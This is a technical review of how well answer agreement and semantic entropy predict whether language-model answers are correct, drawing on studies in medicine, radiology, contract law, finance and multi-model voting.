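A badly designed answer format can make the answers worse. Pishehvar and colleagues at first told their small and large models to answer arithmetic problems with only the final number. This kept both models from writing out their working, and the large model lost most of its advantage on harder problems. The researchers fixed this by letting the models reason first and state the answer at the end, which gave the software a number to compare without restricting the reasoning.

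The other drawbacks are harder to avoid. A form has no place for a condition its designer didn't think of, and a yes-or-no field forces "it depends on the railway" into a wrong yes or no. If the traveller reads a written explanation rather than the form, agreement on the fields doesn't show that the rest of the text can be trusted. Some requests, such as advice on a difficult decision or a summary of a long report, can't be answered on a form without losing much of what the person wanted.

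## Which differences that matter in medicine and law are missed?

Three specialists in obstetrics and gynaecology checked how software had grouped GPT-4o's answers to 105 exam questions and found the groups fully correct for only 30% of the questions. Yet the semantic entropy calculated from those groups separated right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly.

The questions came from a larger test in *Measuring large language model uncertainty in women's health using semantic entropy*, by Penny-Dimri, Bachmann and colleagues. GPT-4o gave ten short free-text answers to each of 1,670 questions from the membership exams of Britain's Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists. The software put two answers in the same group if each implied the other. The researchers compared semantic entropy with perplexity, which measures how improbable the words of an answer were according to the model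 that wrote it. When a language model graded the answers, the AUROC was 0.76 for semantic entropy and 0.62 for perplexity. When the specialists graded the smaller set, it was 0.97 and 0.57.

### How faulty groups can give a useful score

The study's preprint, *Reducing Large Language Model Safety Risks in Women's Health using Semantic Entropy* (2025), counts a question as a success only if every group holds a single meaning and no two groups share one, so a single misplaced answer fails the question. If each answer independently had an 89% chance of being grouped correctly, all ten would be correct only 31% of the time. A 30% success rate is therefore compatible with most answers being grouped correctly.

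Semantic entropy doesn't need exact groups either. Suppose a model names five different conditions in ten answers. Software that splits one of them in two and merges two others has made two mistakes, but it still finds five groups, and the entropy hardly changes. The damaging errors are those that turn one group into several or several into one. In this study, the difference between one group and several carried most of the information:

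| Groups formed from ten answers | Largest group right, according to specialists | Largest group right, according to the language model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 86% |
| 2 | 11% | 32% |
| 3 | 0% | 25% |
| 4 | 0% | 7% |
| 5 | 5% | 11% |

The specialists rejected the largest group of answers on every question with six or more groups. The published percentages imply that 21 of the 105 questions had only one group. A system that accepted answers only on those questions would have accepted 19 right answers and 2 wrong ones, and rejected 3 right ones. Ranking the questions by their number of groups, without calculating any entropy, gives an AUROC of about 0.95.

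The 0.97 may not be reliable, though. Since 19 of 21 single-group answers were right, the true accuracy of such answers could be anywhere from about 70% to 99%. The 105 questions also seem harder than the exam as a whole, since the language model marked about a third of them right, compared with half of the full set.

One result suggests that some of the single groups were false merges. On the 21 questions with one group, the specialists judged the group's meaning right 19 times but the answer with the lowest perplexity right only 12 times. That answer belonged to the same group, so the two counts should match if every group had a single meaning. However, the specialists judged the group and the answer in separate questions, and they may have been stricter with the single answer.

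A scoring rule may also have made the results on the full exam look better than they were. Penny-Dimri and colleagues counted a question as wrong if two groups of answers tied for largest. Suppose all ten answers are right, but the judge mistakenly splits them into two groups of five. The entropy is high and the question counts as wrong, so high entropy appears to have correctly flagged a wrong answer.

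Earlier papers disagreed on which temperature to use. In this study, the AUROC of discrete semantic entropy rose from 0.67 at a temperature of 0.2 to 0.75 at a temperature of 1. At the lower temperature, GPT-4o presumably repeated some of its wrong answers so consistently that the check failed to detect them.

### A better average without better diagnoses

Results from radiology are less encouraging. In *Hallucination Filtering in Radiology Vision-Language Models Using Discrete Semantic Entropy*, Wienholt, Caselitz and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 questions about medical images. Each model answered every question 15 times at a temperature of 1, then judged which of its answers meant the same. The researchers kept questions whose answers had an entropy of at most 0.3, and measured how often a separate low-temperature answer was right.

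The study used base-10 logarithms to calculate entropy, which makes its cutoff more lenient than it looks. A split of nine answers to six has an entropy of 0.29 and passes. The six-to-four split between 5 mg and 50 mg in the earlier dose example would also pass. Under the study's looser cutoff of 0.6, even 15 answers split into groups of four, four, four and three pass.

On VQA-Med 2019, a set of 500 questions, filtering raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 63.2% to 76.1% and kept 373 questions. On a second set of 206 cases that asked for a diagnosis, it raised accuracy from 34.5% to 45.2% and kept 126, so more than half of the answers that passed were wrong. (The paper's combined figure for GPT-4.1, 63.8%, doesn't fit these results, which imply 68.3%.)

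VQA-Med has four kinds of question, with 125 of each. GPT-4.1's results differed sharply between them:

| Question about | Right before filtering | Questions kept | Right among those kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of scan | 83.2% | 115 | 85.2% |
| Plane of the image | 76.0% | 117 | 77.8% |
| Organ | 80.8% | 110 | 83.6% |
| Abnormality | 12.8% | 31 | 9.7% |

Most of the overall gain came from discarding abnormality questions, which GPT-4.1 nearly always got wrong. If the filter had removed the same number of questions of each kind at random, overall accuracy would still have risen to about 74.4%, so the filter's ability to pick out better answers added less than two percentage points. Refusing all abnormality questions would have beaten the filter, with 80% accuracy on the remaining 375 questions and no repeated sampling. The filter helped GPT-4o more, reaching 79.0% when random removal would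 have given about 72.6%.

Radiologists presumably need more help finding abnormalities than recognizing a kidney. On questions about abnormalities, only 3 of the 31 GPT-4.1 answers that passed the filter were right, and 4 of the 11 from GPT-4o. These numbers are too small to show that filtering made GPT-4.1's answers worse, but they give no sign that it helped.

It isn't clear why the other 28 answers from GPT-4.1 passed. The model may have given the same wrong answer nearly every time, or its answers may have split nine to six. It may also have merged answers that a radiologist would keep apart, such as fractures on the left and right. A medical student graded the answers for correctness, and two radiologists settled the doubtful cases, but they did not grade the groups.

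Wienholt and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on the model's own ability to compare answers, and suggest using a separate, clinically validated entailment model instead. That might also save money, since comparing the answers accounted for $0.61 of the about $0.72 that each question cost with GPT-4o.

### Instructions that remove differences

A judge can also miss a difference because it was instructed to ignore it. In *Calibrated?*, Testoni and Calixto (2026) studied whether mentioning a patient's sexual orientation or religion affects how well models answer US medical licensing questions, and how well agreement reflects their accuracy. In the free-text part of the study, GPT-5-mini was instructed to group answers that recommended the same drug, drug class, diagnosis or management, even if they differed in level of detail.

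Suppose a patient with asthma needs a beta blocker, and six of a model's ten answers are metoprolol and four are propranolol. Grouping the answers by drug class gives full agreement. But propranolol also acts on the airways and can trigger a dangerous asthma attack, while metoprolol acts mainly on the heart. Grouping by drug would give a self-consistency of 0.6. Even then, a difference in dose could be missed, because "5 mg" and "50 mg" of one drug would be grouped together.

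The prompt is also inconsistent. Under another line, the judge must separate answers that recommend "different drugs or drug classes". Metoprolol and propranolol are different drugs in the same class, so the judge should merge them under one line and separate them under the other, and the result depends on which line GPT-5-mini follows.

Testoni and Calixto argue that semantic entropy needs only a reasonable grouping of answers, not a uniquely correct one. That argument holds for an exam question about which class of drug to use, but not for a prescription. They inspected 50 groups by hand to confirm that the answers in each were similar in meaning. This check can find answers that were wrongly grouped together, but not answers that were wrongly separated. It can also miss groups that mix different drugs, because answers naming different drugs can still be similar in meaning.

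The grading method could also hide false merges. GPT-5-mini graded one randomly chosen answer from each group, and the rest of the group received the same grade. If a group contained six right answers and four wrong ones, the study would record either ten right or ten wrong. An intensive care clinician checked 82 of the grades and agreed with 89% of them, but this check didn't test whether the answers in a group belonged together.

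A safer instruction would name the differences that matter. For prescriptions, the instruction could be to group two answers only if a nurse following either one would give the same drug, at the same dose, by the same route and at the same times. An answer without a dose would then go in a separate group, which is right if the nurse needs to know the dose.

An ordinary embedding judge, which compares texts by cosine similarity, can't follow such an instruction. In *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction*, Spaanderman, Prathaban and colleagues (2025) had models extract facts from pathology and radiology reports at three European hospitals. One method sampled several answers and returned either the majority answer or the one closest to the others by cosine similarity. They also used cosine similarity to grade free-text fields such as the type of disease,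 so an answer that names a closely related but wrong disease could be selected and still get a good grade. For fields with fixed options, such as whether a tumour is present, they compared the values directly, which avoids this problem.

### Synonyms counted as different answers

Doctors can often state the same finding in several ways, and a strict judge can count these as different answers. Byun, Corbeil and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*, had three language models decide whether answers to questions about medical images meant the same as the reference answers. A human expert, whom the paper doesn't identify as a physician, labelled 125 of the pairs, 77 as equivalent and 48 as different.

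| Judge | Equivalent pairs rejected | Different pairs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 19 of 77 (25%) | 6 of 48 (13%) |
| Qwen3-30B | 3 of 77 (4%) | 12 of 48 (25%) |
| GPT-5 | 34 of 77 (44%) | 2 of 48 (4%) |

GPT-5 was the strictest of the three judges. For example, it did not accept "no disease" or "no damage" as equivalent to "none". This strictness made it the worst at recognizing equivalent answers and the best at keeping different ones apart.

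The judge's error rates in the table would have a large effect on an agreement score. Suppose a model gives ten answers that mean the same thing but are worded differently. The average share of pairs judged to agree would be 0.56 with GPT-5 as the judge and 0.96 with Qwen3-30B. If all ten answers had different meanings, it would be 0.04 with GPT-5 and 0.25 with Qwen3-30B. Using GPT-5 would therefore send many sound answers to a doctor for review, while using Qwen3-30B would miss more real disagreements.

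The rates for pairs whose answers differ are too pessimistic for ordinary use, because the 125 pairs the expert labelled included all 55 on which the judges had disagreed. All three judges rejected 410 of the full set of 500 pairs, and the expert's sample suggests that nearly all of those rejections were correct. When those pairs are included, Qwen3-30B accepted only about 3% of the pairs that differed. GPT-5's 44% doesn't shrink in the same way, because the expert had already labelled every pair that at least one judge accepted, so any equivalent pairs still missing from the count are ones that GPT-5 also rejected.

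Byun and colleagues chose Qwen3-4B both to grade answers and to group the 20 samples they drew for each question. They preferred a judge that rarely accepts wrong matches, because wrong matches inflate a model's measured accuracy. Qwen3-4B was also cheap to run. The same preference makes sense for grouping when a missed disagreement could hurt a patient, as in the dose example.

Experts don't always agree on what counts as the same, which limits how well any judge can do. In Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026), *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, two experts and GPT-5.4-mini labelled statements from AI-written conclusions as supported, contradicted or not supported by published reviews of medical evidence. The experts gave the same label 69% of the time, and the model matched them 70% of the time on average. They also judged whether an AI-written conclusion covered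 a given fact from the review's own conclusions. On that task, the experts agreed with each other 83% of the time and with the model 85% of the time.

By this standard, the model was as good as another expert. But if two experts disagree about nearly a third of the statements, such answers may not have a single correct grouping. A system could treat disputed pairs as uncertain instead of forcing a yes or no, or it could ask a narrower question about the one fact the doctor needs.

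*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies that used language models to evaluate medical text. When the models were compared with human experts, agreement was often moderate to strong, but it varied considerably between tasks. A good result on one task, such as grading exam answers, is therefore weak evidence that the same model can tell whether two prescriptions or two scan reports agree.

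### How one word changes an obligation

In a contract, a word that looks minor can determine who owes what. Suppose a company asks a model several times about its rights and duties under a supply contract. The answers in the table are invented.

| Change | One answer | Another answer | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Must" becomes "may" | You must inspect the goods within five days | You may inspect the goods within five days | A company that treats inspection as optional could lose its right to complain about defects |
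| "Before" becomes "after" | You must pay before the goods are shipped | You must pay after the goods are shipped | The risk of losing money moves from the buyer to the seller |
| An exception disappears | You can cancel an order unless production has started | You can cancel an order | A company could cancel too late and still owe the full price |
| "And" becomes "or" | You can end the contract if a delivery is late and you have sent a warning | You can end the contract if a delivery is late or you have sent a warning | A company could end the contract without having the right to do so |

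A judge that requires each answer to imply the other should separate all four pairs, but one that accepts implication in one direction, like the method of Kaur and colleagues described earlier, could merge three of them. Anyone who must inspect the goods is also allowed to, so "must" implies "may". A right to cancel any order implies a right to cancel orders that aren't yet in production. If either a late delivery or a warning is enough to end the contract, then both together are enough. In the fourth pair, about payment, neither answer implies the other.

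In law, the extra detail that a one-way rule ignores is often a condition, and without that condition the shorter answer covers more cases than the longer one.

A judge that requires two-way implication still has to detect the changed word. As described earlier, embeddings handled a change from "must" to "should" badly, and language models rating similarity gave little weight to a swap of "and" and "or". Asking the judge about legal effect might work better, for example whether someone who followed either answer would have the same duties, deadlines and ways out of the contract.

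The two possible mistakes also differ in cost. If the company treats "may" in the contract as "must", it carries out an unnecessary inspection, but if it treats "must" as "may", it could lose a claim worth far more than the inspection. A self-consistency score doesn't account for this difference, so it is worth checking the contract even when the answers are correctly grouped as nine for "may" and one for "must".

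Legal terms can lead the judging model to group answers that differ or separate answers that match. "Terminate" and "rescind" can look like synonyms, but terminating a contract usually ends only future duties, while rescinding it undoes the contract from the start. A model without legal knowledge might group them. A contract may also define "Notice" as a letter sent by registered post. "Send Notice" and "send a registered letter" are then the same instruction, though they wouldn't be under a contract that defines the term differently. To recognize the match, the model needs the contract's definitions as well as the question and answers.

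### Altered contracts

Missing text can matter as much as changed text. *Better Call CLAUSE* (Roy Choudhury, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2025) cites an American case in which a construction contract lacked a waiver of consequential damages, which are losses such as the profits a client loses after a breach. The omission led to a liability of $14.5 million, more than twenty times the fee for the work.

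Their benchmark, CLAUSE, tests whether language models notice flaws of this sort. The researchers had language models insert about 24,000 alterations into more than 7,500 files based on real contracts. Some alterations contradict another part of the contract, and others conflict with a law. Both sets use the same five kinds of change (the examples here are invented):

- **Ambiguity:** "within 30 days" becomes "within a reasonable time".
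- **Omission:** an exception or a required clause disappears.
- **Misaligned terminology:** the contract defines "Goods", but a later clause refers to "Products".
- **Structural flaw:** a clause refers to a section that no longer exists.
- **Inconsistency:** one clause allows 30 days for payment and another allows 60.

In the simplest test, four models received original and altered contracts and answered yes or no to whether there were any discrepancies. The table covers one kind of change, omissions that clash with other parts of the contract, in the larger of the two collections. The last column was calculated for this report from the paper's accuracy, precision and recall figures.

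| Model | Accuracy | Altered contracts flagged | Originals flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 96% | about 95% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 49% | 72% | about 73% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 39% | 68% | about 88% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 34% | 49% | about 81% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash caught nearly every altered contract, but only because it answered "yes" for almost every contract, altered or not. None of the four models flagged altered contracts noticeably more often than originals. Judged only by the share of alterations caught, Gemini 2.5 Flash would have seemed an excellent checker. An equivalence judge that labels almost every pair "different" would likewise seem excellent if judged only by the share of real differences it caught.

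These scores probably understate how well a current model could compare two short legal answers. All four models are well behind the best ones of late 2026. Finding an unknown flaw in a long contract is also harder than deciding whether two sentences impose the same duty. Some of the flagged originals may also contain actual discrepancies, since they are real contracts that people drafted imperfectly.

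Only one legal expert helped check the data, by confirming that the kinds of alteration were realistic. Three specialists in language processing then reviewed a quarter of the alterations and accepted 98.6% of those as meaningful contradictions. The graders in *Beyond Case Law* weren't legal specialists either, and a lawyer might apply a different standard.

CLAUSE records the original and altered wording of each passage, so it could support a more direct test of equivalence judges. Lawyers could select alterations that change someone's rights or duties, and write a faithful rewording of each original passage. An equivalence judge would then compare each original with its altered and reworded versions, which would give the judge's false-merge and false-split rates for legal text.

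## When answers are exactly the same, how often are they right?

Multiple-choice and numerical tests require little or no judgment about whether two answers are the same. If a model gives the same wrong answer to a question every time on such a test, a false merge can't be the reason. These tests therefore let us check separately whether identical answers tend to be right.

Accuracy varies widely. GPT-4.1 was wrong on nearly half of the hard science questions where at least 80% of its samples agreed. On financial exams, two newer models were wrong on about 6% of the answers they gave consistently.

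### Fifty samples per question

Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed coursework by 53 students in a graduate computer science class. The students put questions to three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and sampled 50 answers each time, for a total of 265,000. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions with four options each, and from AIME, an American mathematics competition in which every answer is a whole number.

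Ding used a rank correlation to measure how well self-consistency predicts whether the most common answer is right. The correlation is 0 if the two are unrelated and 1 if they always rise together. It was positive in all 12 combinations of test and experimental condition but never strong, ranging from 0.20 to 0.38 on the science questions and from 0.31 to 0.59 in mathematics. Agreement may mean more in mathematics because a model is unlikely to repeat the same number many times by chance. On a question with four options, at least 13 of 50 samples must match.

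Lucky guesses also weaken the signal on multiple-choice tests, because they look just like unlucky ones. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, turns this into an upper limit. Suppose a model with accuracy *a* knows the answer to a fraction *K* of the questions and guesses on the rest, with a chance *c* of being right. Then K = (a − c)/(1 − c), and the highest AUROC to expect from any score based on the model's own output is

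(K + ½(1 − K)c) / a

GPT-4.1's most common answer was right on 48% of the science questions, which gives a *K* of 0.31 and a limit of 0.82. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) reanalysed Ding's data in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* and found that the actual AUROC of GPT-4.1's self-consistency was 0.61. Guessing therefore explains only part of the weakness.

The table shows what would happen on the science questions if a system accepted answers with at least 80% agreement. The last column can be calculated from Ding's other figures.

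| Model | Answers accepted | Right among those accepted | Right among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 50% | 50% | about 30% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 62% | 64% | about 32% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, writing out its reasoning | 59% | 72% | about 38% |
| GPT-4.1 | 77% | 52% | about 35% |

Answers with high agreement were more likely to be right for every model, but agreement helped least with GPT-4.1, the largest of the three. GPT-4.1's answers agreed with each other more often than mini's did on the same questions, but they were right slightly less often. Zhang, Tang and colleagues found that even when all 50 samples matched, GPT-4.1 was right only 59% of the time and mini 74%, or 83% when mini wrote out its reasoning.

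These models date from 2025 and are far behind the best models of late 2026. The participants wrote their own prompts, and nobody recorded the exact model versions. Ding repeated the comparison with known model versions on 48 questions and again found that GPT-4.1 was more self-consistent than mini but no more accurate. Some GPQA questions seem ambiguous or seem to have a wrong answer key, which makes confident errors look more common than they are.

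In a small test, Ding drew ten samples from each of three newer Claude models from Anthropic on the same 48 questions. Opus 4.7 reached 80% agreement on 88% of the questions, and 36% of those answers were wrong. For Sonnet 4.6, 20% of high-agreement answers were wrong, and the correlation between agreement and correctness was 0.74. Agreement can therefore be a fairly good signal of correctness for one model, as with Sonnet 4.6, but a poor one for another model from the same company.

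Part of the agreement on multiple-choice tests comes from the position of the options. When Ding shuffled them, GPT-4.1's most common answer kept the same content across orders on only 56% of questions, and mini's on 35%. Both models also chose option D less often than chance, regardless of its content. A simple precaution is to shuffle the options between samples and compare the content of the answers instead of their letters. If a model tends to pick a particular position, its answers will then differ in content.

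### How far agreement raises the odds

Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, tested GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 800 questions about finance. Most came from professional exams with multiple-choice answers, and a quarter asked for a calculation from financial tables. The models answered each question and three variants of it, such as rewordings, translations, or copies with the options in a different order. The paper covers ten kinds of variation and scores agreement as

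1 − H / ln n

where *H* is the entropy of the answers and *n* is their number. The cutoff for high agreement was 0.8. With four answers, a split of three to one scores only 0.59, so a multiple-choice question passes only if all four answers match.

| | Right | Wrong | Total | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High agreement | 19,579 | 1,213 | 20,792 | 5.8% |
| Lower agreement | 1,577 | 801 | 2,378 | 34% |
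| All | 21,156 | 2,014 | 23,170 | 8.7% |

Agreement is clearly informative here, since answers without it were almost six times as likely to be wrong. Accepting only high-agreement answers lowers the error rate by a third, from 8.7% to 5.8%. This check accepts 90% of all answers and 60% of the wrong ones, while a useless check that accepted the same share of answers would have let through about 90% of the wrong ones. However, two thirds of the answers the check rejects are right.

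The difference between 5.8% here and 48% for GPT-4.1 has more to do with the difficulty of the questions than with the quality of the signal. In the financial data, 92.5% of the right answers and 60.2% of the wrong ones had high agreement, so high agreement multiplies the odds that an answer is right by 0.925/0.602, or 1.54. The odds were already 10.5 to 1, and high agreement raises them to about 16 to 1. If a model were right on only half of the questions, the same signal would raise even odds to 1.54 to 1, and 39% of the answers with high agreement would be wrong.

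Ding's figures imply a multiplier of about 1.2 for GPT-4.1 on the science questions, and 1.9 for mini when it wrote out its reasoning. Even with GPT-4.1's weaker multiplier, the error rate among accepted financial answers would have been only 7.5%. Anyone deciding how far to trust agreement should therefore first find out how often the model is right on that kind of question.

The share of errors that passed also varied between the exams. It was 48% on the first level of the Chartered Financial Analyst exam, 58% on the harder second level, and 83% on the calculations. The 83% figure is surprising because agreement on a number worked comparatively well in Ding's mathematics test. This may be because a model that takes the wrong row from a table, or misunderstands what to calculate, gets the same wrong number each time.

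Zhang, Gondara and Novikova also argue that a stricter cutoff wouldn't help, because the number of accepted errors hardly changes between cutoffs of 0.6 and 1. But four multiple-choice answers can't score between 0.59 and 1, so the number could hardly have changed. A test with more answers per question would be more informative. The 23,170 observations are also far from independent, since they come from the same 800 questions.

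The paper suggests that anyone who uses such a check should publish three figures, broken down by kind of variation:

- the error rate among accepted answers (5.8% in this case);
- the share of all wrong answers that the check accepts (60%);
- the share of accepted errors in which every variant gets the identical wrong answer (77.7%).

Calculating them requires a small set of questions with known answers. The third figure is hard to interpret. Under the scoring formula, nearly all accepted multiple-choice errors should be identical across the variants, but the paper counts none of 67 as identical when the variants added irrelevant text. The paper presumably compares answers differently for this figure.

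### Why more samples don't remove a shared error

Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question in 40% of its samples, one particular wrong answer in 50%, and various other answers in the rest. The most common answer among 50 samples is right only about 23% of the time, among 200 samples about 7%, and among 1,000 almost never. Drawing more samples removes the random error but not the model's tendency to give the wrong answer. If the two percentages were swapped, drawing more samples would help, and the most common answer among 200 would be right about 93% of the time.

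On hard questions, voting can be less accurate than taking a single answer. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) found that voting reduced small models' chances of a right answer on most GPQA questions. Althoubi reports that this happened on 57% of questions for one model and 66% for another. Overall accuracy can still rise, because on other questions the right answer has a modest lead and voting makes it almost certain to be chosen.

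Zhang, Tang and colleagues tested whether wrong samples agree only because some wrong answers are more likely than others on a given question. They took the cases in which GPT-4.1's most common answer was wrong and simulated independent samples. When the simulation made all the wrong options equally likely, it reproduced only 34% to 55% of the observed agreement. When it instead estimated how likely each wrong answer was from other sets of samples for the same question, it reproduced 81% to 93% on the science questions and 59% to 78% in mathematics. For five open-weight models, this second method reproduced nearly all of the agreement on both tests.

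So independent samples can still agree on a wrong answer, because the model is likely to give that answer each time. The analysis doesn't show why the wrong answer is so likely. The unexplained part of GPT-4.1's agreement may come from the prompts, since each participant in Ding's class wrote their own, and the most likely answer can change with the prompt. The open-weight models, by contrast, all received one fixed prompt.

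The wording of the prompt seems to matter. For GPT-4.1 mini, Zhang, Tang and colleagues compared pairs of 50-sample sets that different people had drawn for the same science question. The most common answer differed between the two sets 40% of the time. Even when at least 98% of the samples in one set agreed, the other set had a different most common answer 17% of the time. Fifty samples from one prompt can't reveal these differences, so it makes sense to spread the samples over several wordings. This won't catch every error, since many of the errors in the financial study persisted after rewording.

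Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied how consistent errors change with model size in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They counted an error as consistent if all 15 samples had the same meaning as the model's main answer. Because the answers were short free text, they used an entailment model to compare them. In two model families, ranging from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many consistent ones, or slightly more. An agreement check would therefore catch a smaller share of a larger model's mistakes.

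Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.36 to 0.54 on consistent errors, compared with 0.82 to 0.92 on inconsistent ones. This follows almost directly from the definition, since a consistent error has an entropy of zero. Other methods also did worse on consistent errors, which is more informative. Tan and colleagues trained small classifiers to recognize errors from a model's internal activity, and these reached 0.75 to 0.86 on consistent errors, compared with 0.86 to 0.96 on inconsistent ones. Tan and colleagues suggest that common misconceptions in the training data or biases from later training could cause consistent errors, but they didn't test either explanation.

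### Reasoning makes wrong answers more alike

Many newer models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Althoubi measured how this affects agreement in two Qwen3 models, with 8 billion and 32 billion parameters, whose reasoning can be switched on or off. Each model is compared with itself, so differences in size or training can't explain the results.

For each question, Althoubi calculated the chance that two randomly chosen wrong answers are identical:

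C = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1))

where *n* is the number of wrong samples and nₐ is the number that give the wrong answer *a*. If four of five wrong samples say 12 and the fifth says 15, C is (4 × 3)/(5 × 4), or 0.6. The table gives the averages for the smaller model, with eight samples per question.

| Test | Wrong answers identical, reasoning off | Reasoning on | Questions with under half of samples right, reasoning off | Reasoning on |
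|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 0.38 | 0.51 | 11% | 3% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 0.14 | 0.26 | 80% | 17% |
| AMC (mathematics) | 0.22 | 0.25 | 31% | 6% |
| GPQA (four options) | 0.65 | 0.77 | 47% | 34% |
| MMLU-Pro (ten options) | 0.60 | 0.75 | 21% | 15% |

With reasoning on, wrong answers matched each other more often on all five tests, and the larger model showed the same pattern. Althoubi could limit nine of the ten comparisons to questions that the model got wrong at least twice in both modes, and the difference remained in all nine. This suggests that the difference doesn't arise only because reasoning solves the easier questions and leaves those with a tempting wrong answer.

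Reasoning still reduced the share of questions on which most samples were wrong, from 37% to 14% averaged over both models. But agreement became a slightly weaker sign of the errors that remained. For the smaller model, agreement's AUROC fell from 0.95 to 0.92 on MATH-500 and from 0.87 to 0.81 on the other four tests combined. The larger model showed similar drops, although the results for individual tests were mixed.

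Giving more weight to confident samples didn't help. Althoubi tried seven ways of weighting the votes on eight models and five tests, and none of the 280 combinations was significantly better than a plain majority vote. The weighted vote picked the same answer as the plain one in 98.5% of cases.

Finding a doubtful answer also doesn't guarantee a better one. Ding simulated a system that passed questions with low agreement to larger GPT-4.1 models. The system got at most 36% of the science and mathematics questions right, while using GPT-4.1 mini for every question got 40%, because the largest model was no better than mini. In a small test in Sethi's *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026), agreement between answers to reworded prompts separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.99, but the system's final results were no better than with a single sample. Agreement is more useful for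 saving money. In Ding's data, a system that stopped sampling once the answers agreed would have used 60% fewer samples with the same error rate.

### Does agreement between different models count for more?

A second model may not share the first one's favourite wrong answers. How much its agreement adds depends on how often the two are wrong on the same questions. A standard formula from survey statistics expresses this as an effective number of votes:

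n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here *n* is the number of models and *r* is the average correlation between their errors. The models count as *n* independent votes if *r* is 0 and as one vote if *r* is 1. If *r* is 0.3, ten models count as 2.7 independent votes and a hundred count as 3.3. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) shows that the number of independent votes can never exceed 1/*r* when *r* is positive, however many models vote.

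Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine models from seven families. The models did the same three-way classification as an entailment model, and a label counted as right if most of 100 people had chosen it. The correlation was 0.391, so the nine models were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent votes. Their majority was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, almost the same as the best single model's 71.8%.

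All nine models agreed on 319 items and were right on 90.9% of them, compared with about 63% of the rest, so unanimity was still informative. But nine independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time when they all agreed. Two such judges would have been right about 90% of the time, assuming their errors were split evenly between the two wrong labels. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) points out that the formula describes the average of the errors, not a vote, so the close match with 90.9% is partly luck. Kohli's sample also included many items on which people disagreed, so some of the "errors" are debatable.

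A panel gains more from models of different families than from variations on one model. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labels in online shops, measured an average correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. Its 21 judges were worth about 2.6 independent votes, but unlike Kohli's panel, they clearly did better together than any one of them alone.

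The largest comparison is *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, which covers more than 350 models. On one collection of four-option questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. On another collection, mostly with ten options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies. Some agreement above the random rate is to be expected, because test writers include wrong options that look plausible, and people who don't know the answer probably converge on them too.

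When models share wrong answers, a majority vote can be less accurate than the best model in the group. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but a vote doesn't identify which one.

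When almost every model rejects the official answer, the official answer may be wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found seven questions on which at least 36 of 37 models gave the same "wrong" answer. In six of them, the official answer was wrong or more than one option was correct. Such cases are rare, but they can make near-unanimous agreement look less reliable in tests than it is.

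Zhang, Gondara and Novikova found that GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 both made high-agreement errors on 159 of 4,264 items, compared with about 45 expected if the models' errors had been independent. If such errors were as common on these items as in the whole study, each model made roughly 220 of them and shared most of them with the other. But some questions are hard for any model, so errors would overlap even without a common misconception. The count also doesn't show how often the two models gave the same wrong answer. Where their answers differed, comparing them would have revealed that at least one was wrong.

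Tan and colleagues report a much more hopeful figure. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a consistent error. Training their classifiers on the internal activity of two models instead of one raised the AUROC on consistent errors from 0.75–0.86 to 0.81–0.93.

The two results are less contradictory than they look. Tan and colleagues counted only cases where models gave the same wrong answer, and their questions were not multiple choice, which left more ways to be wrong. Their models were also older and less capable, and the large comparison suggests that errors become more alike as models improve. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues, 2026) also reports that, in free text, when one model answers consistently, other models disagree with it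 more if its answer is wrong than if it is right.

*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) offers a way to think about the difference by assuming that each question has one popular wrong answer, which a model gives with probability *s* when it errs. If three models all err and choose independently, they all give that answer with probability *s*³, which is 73% if *s* is 0.9 and 3% if *s* is 0.3. So models that are often wrong can still be a useful check, as long as they are wrong in different ways.

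When many models agree on an answer, it is usually right. *Agentic retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability under model variability* (2026) tested 34 models on 169 radiology questions, first directly and then in a system that looked up information for them. Looking up information increased agreement on 106 questions, and the majority answer was right on 95 of these and wrong on the other 11.

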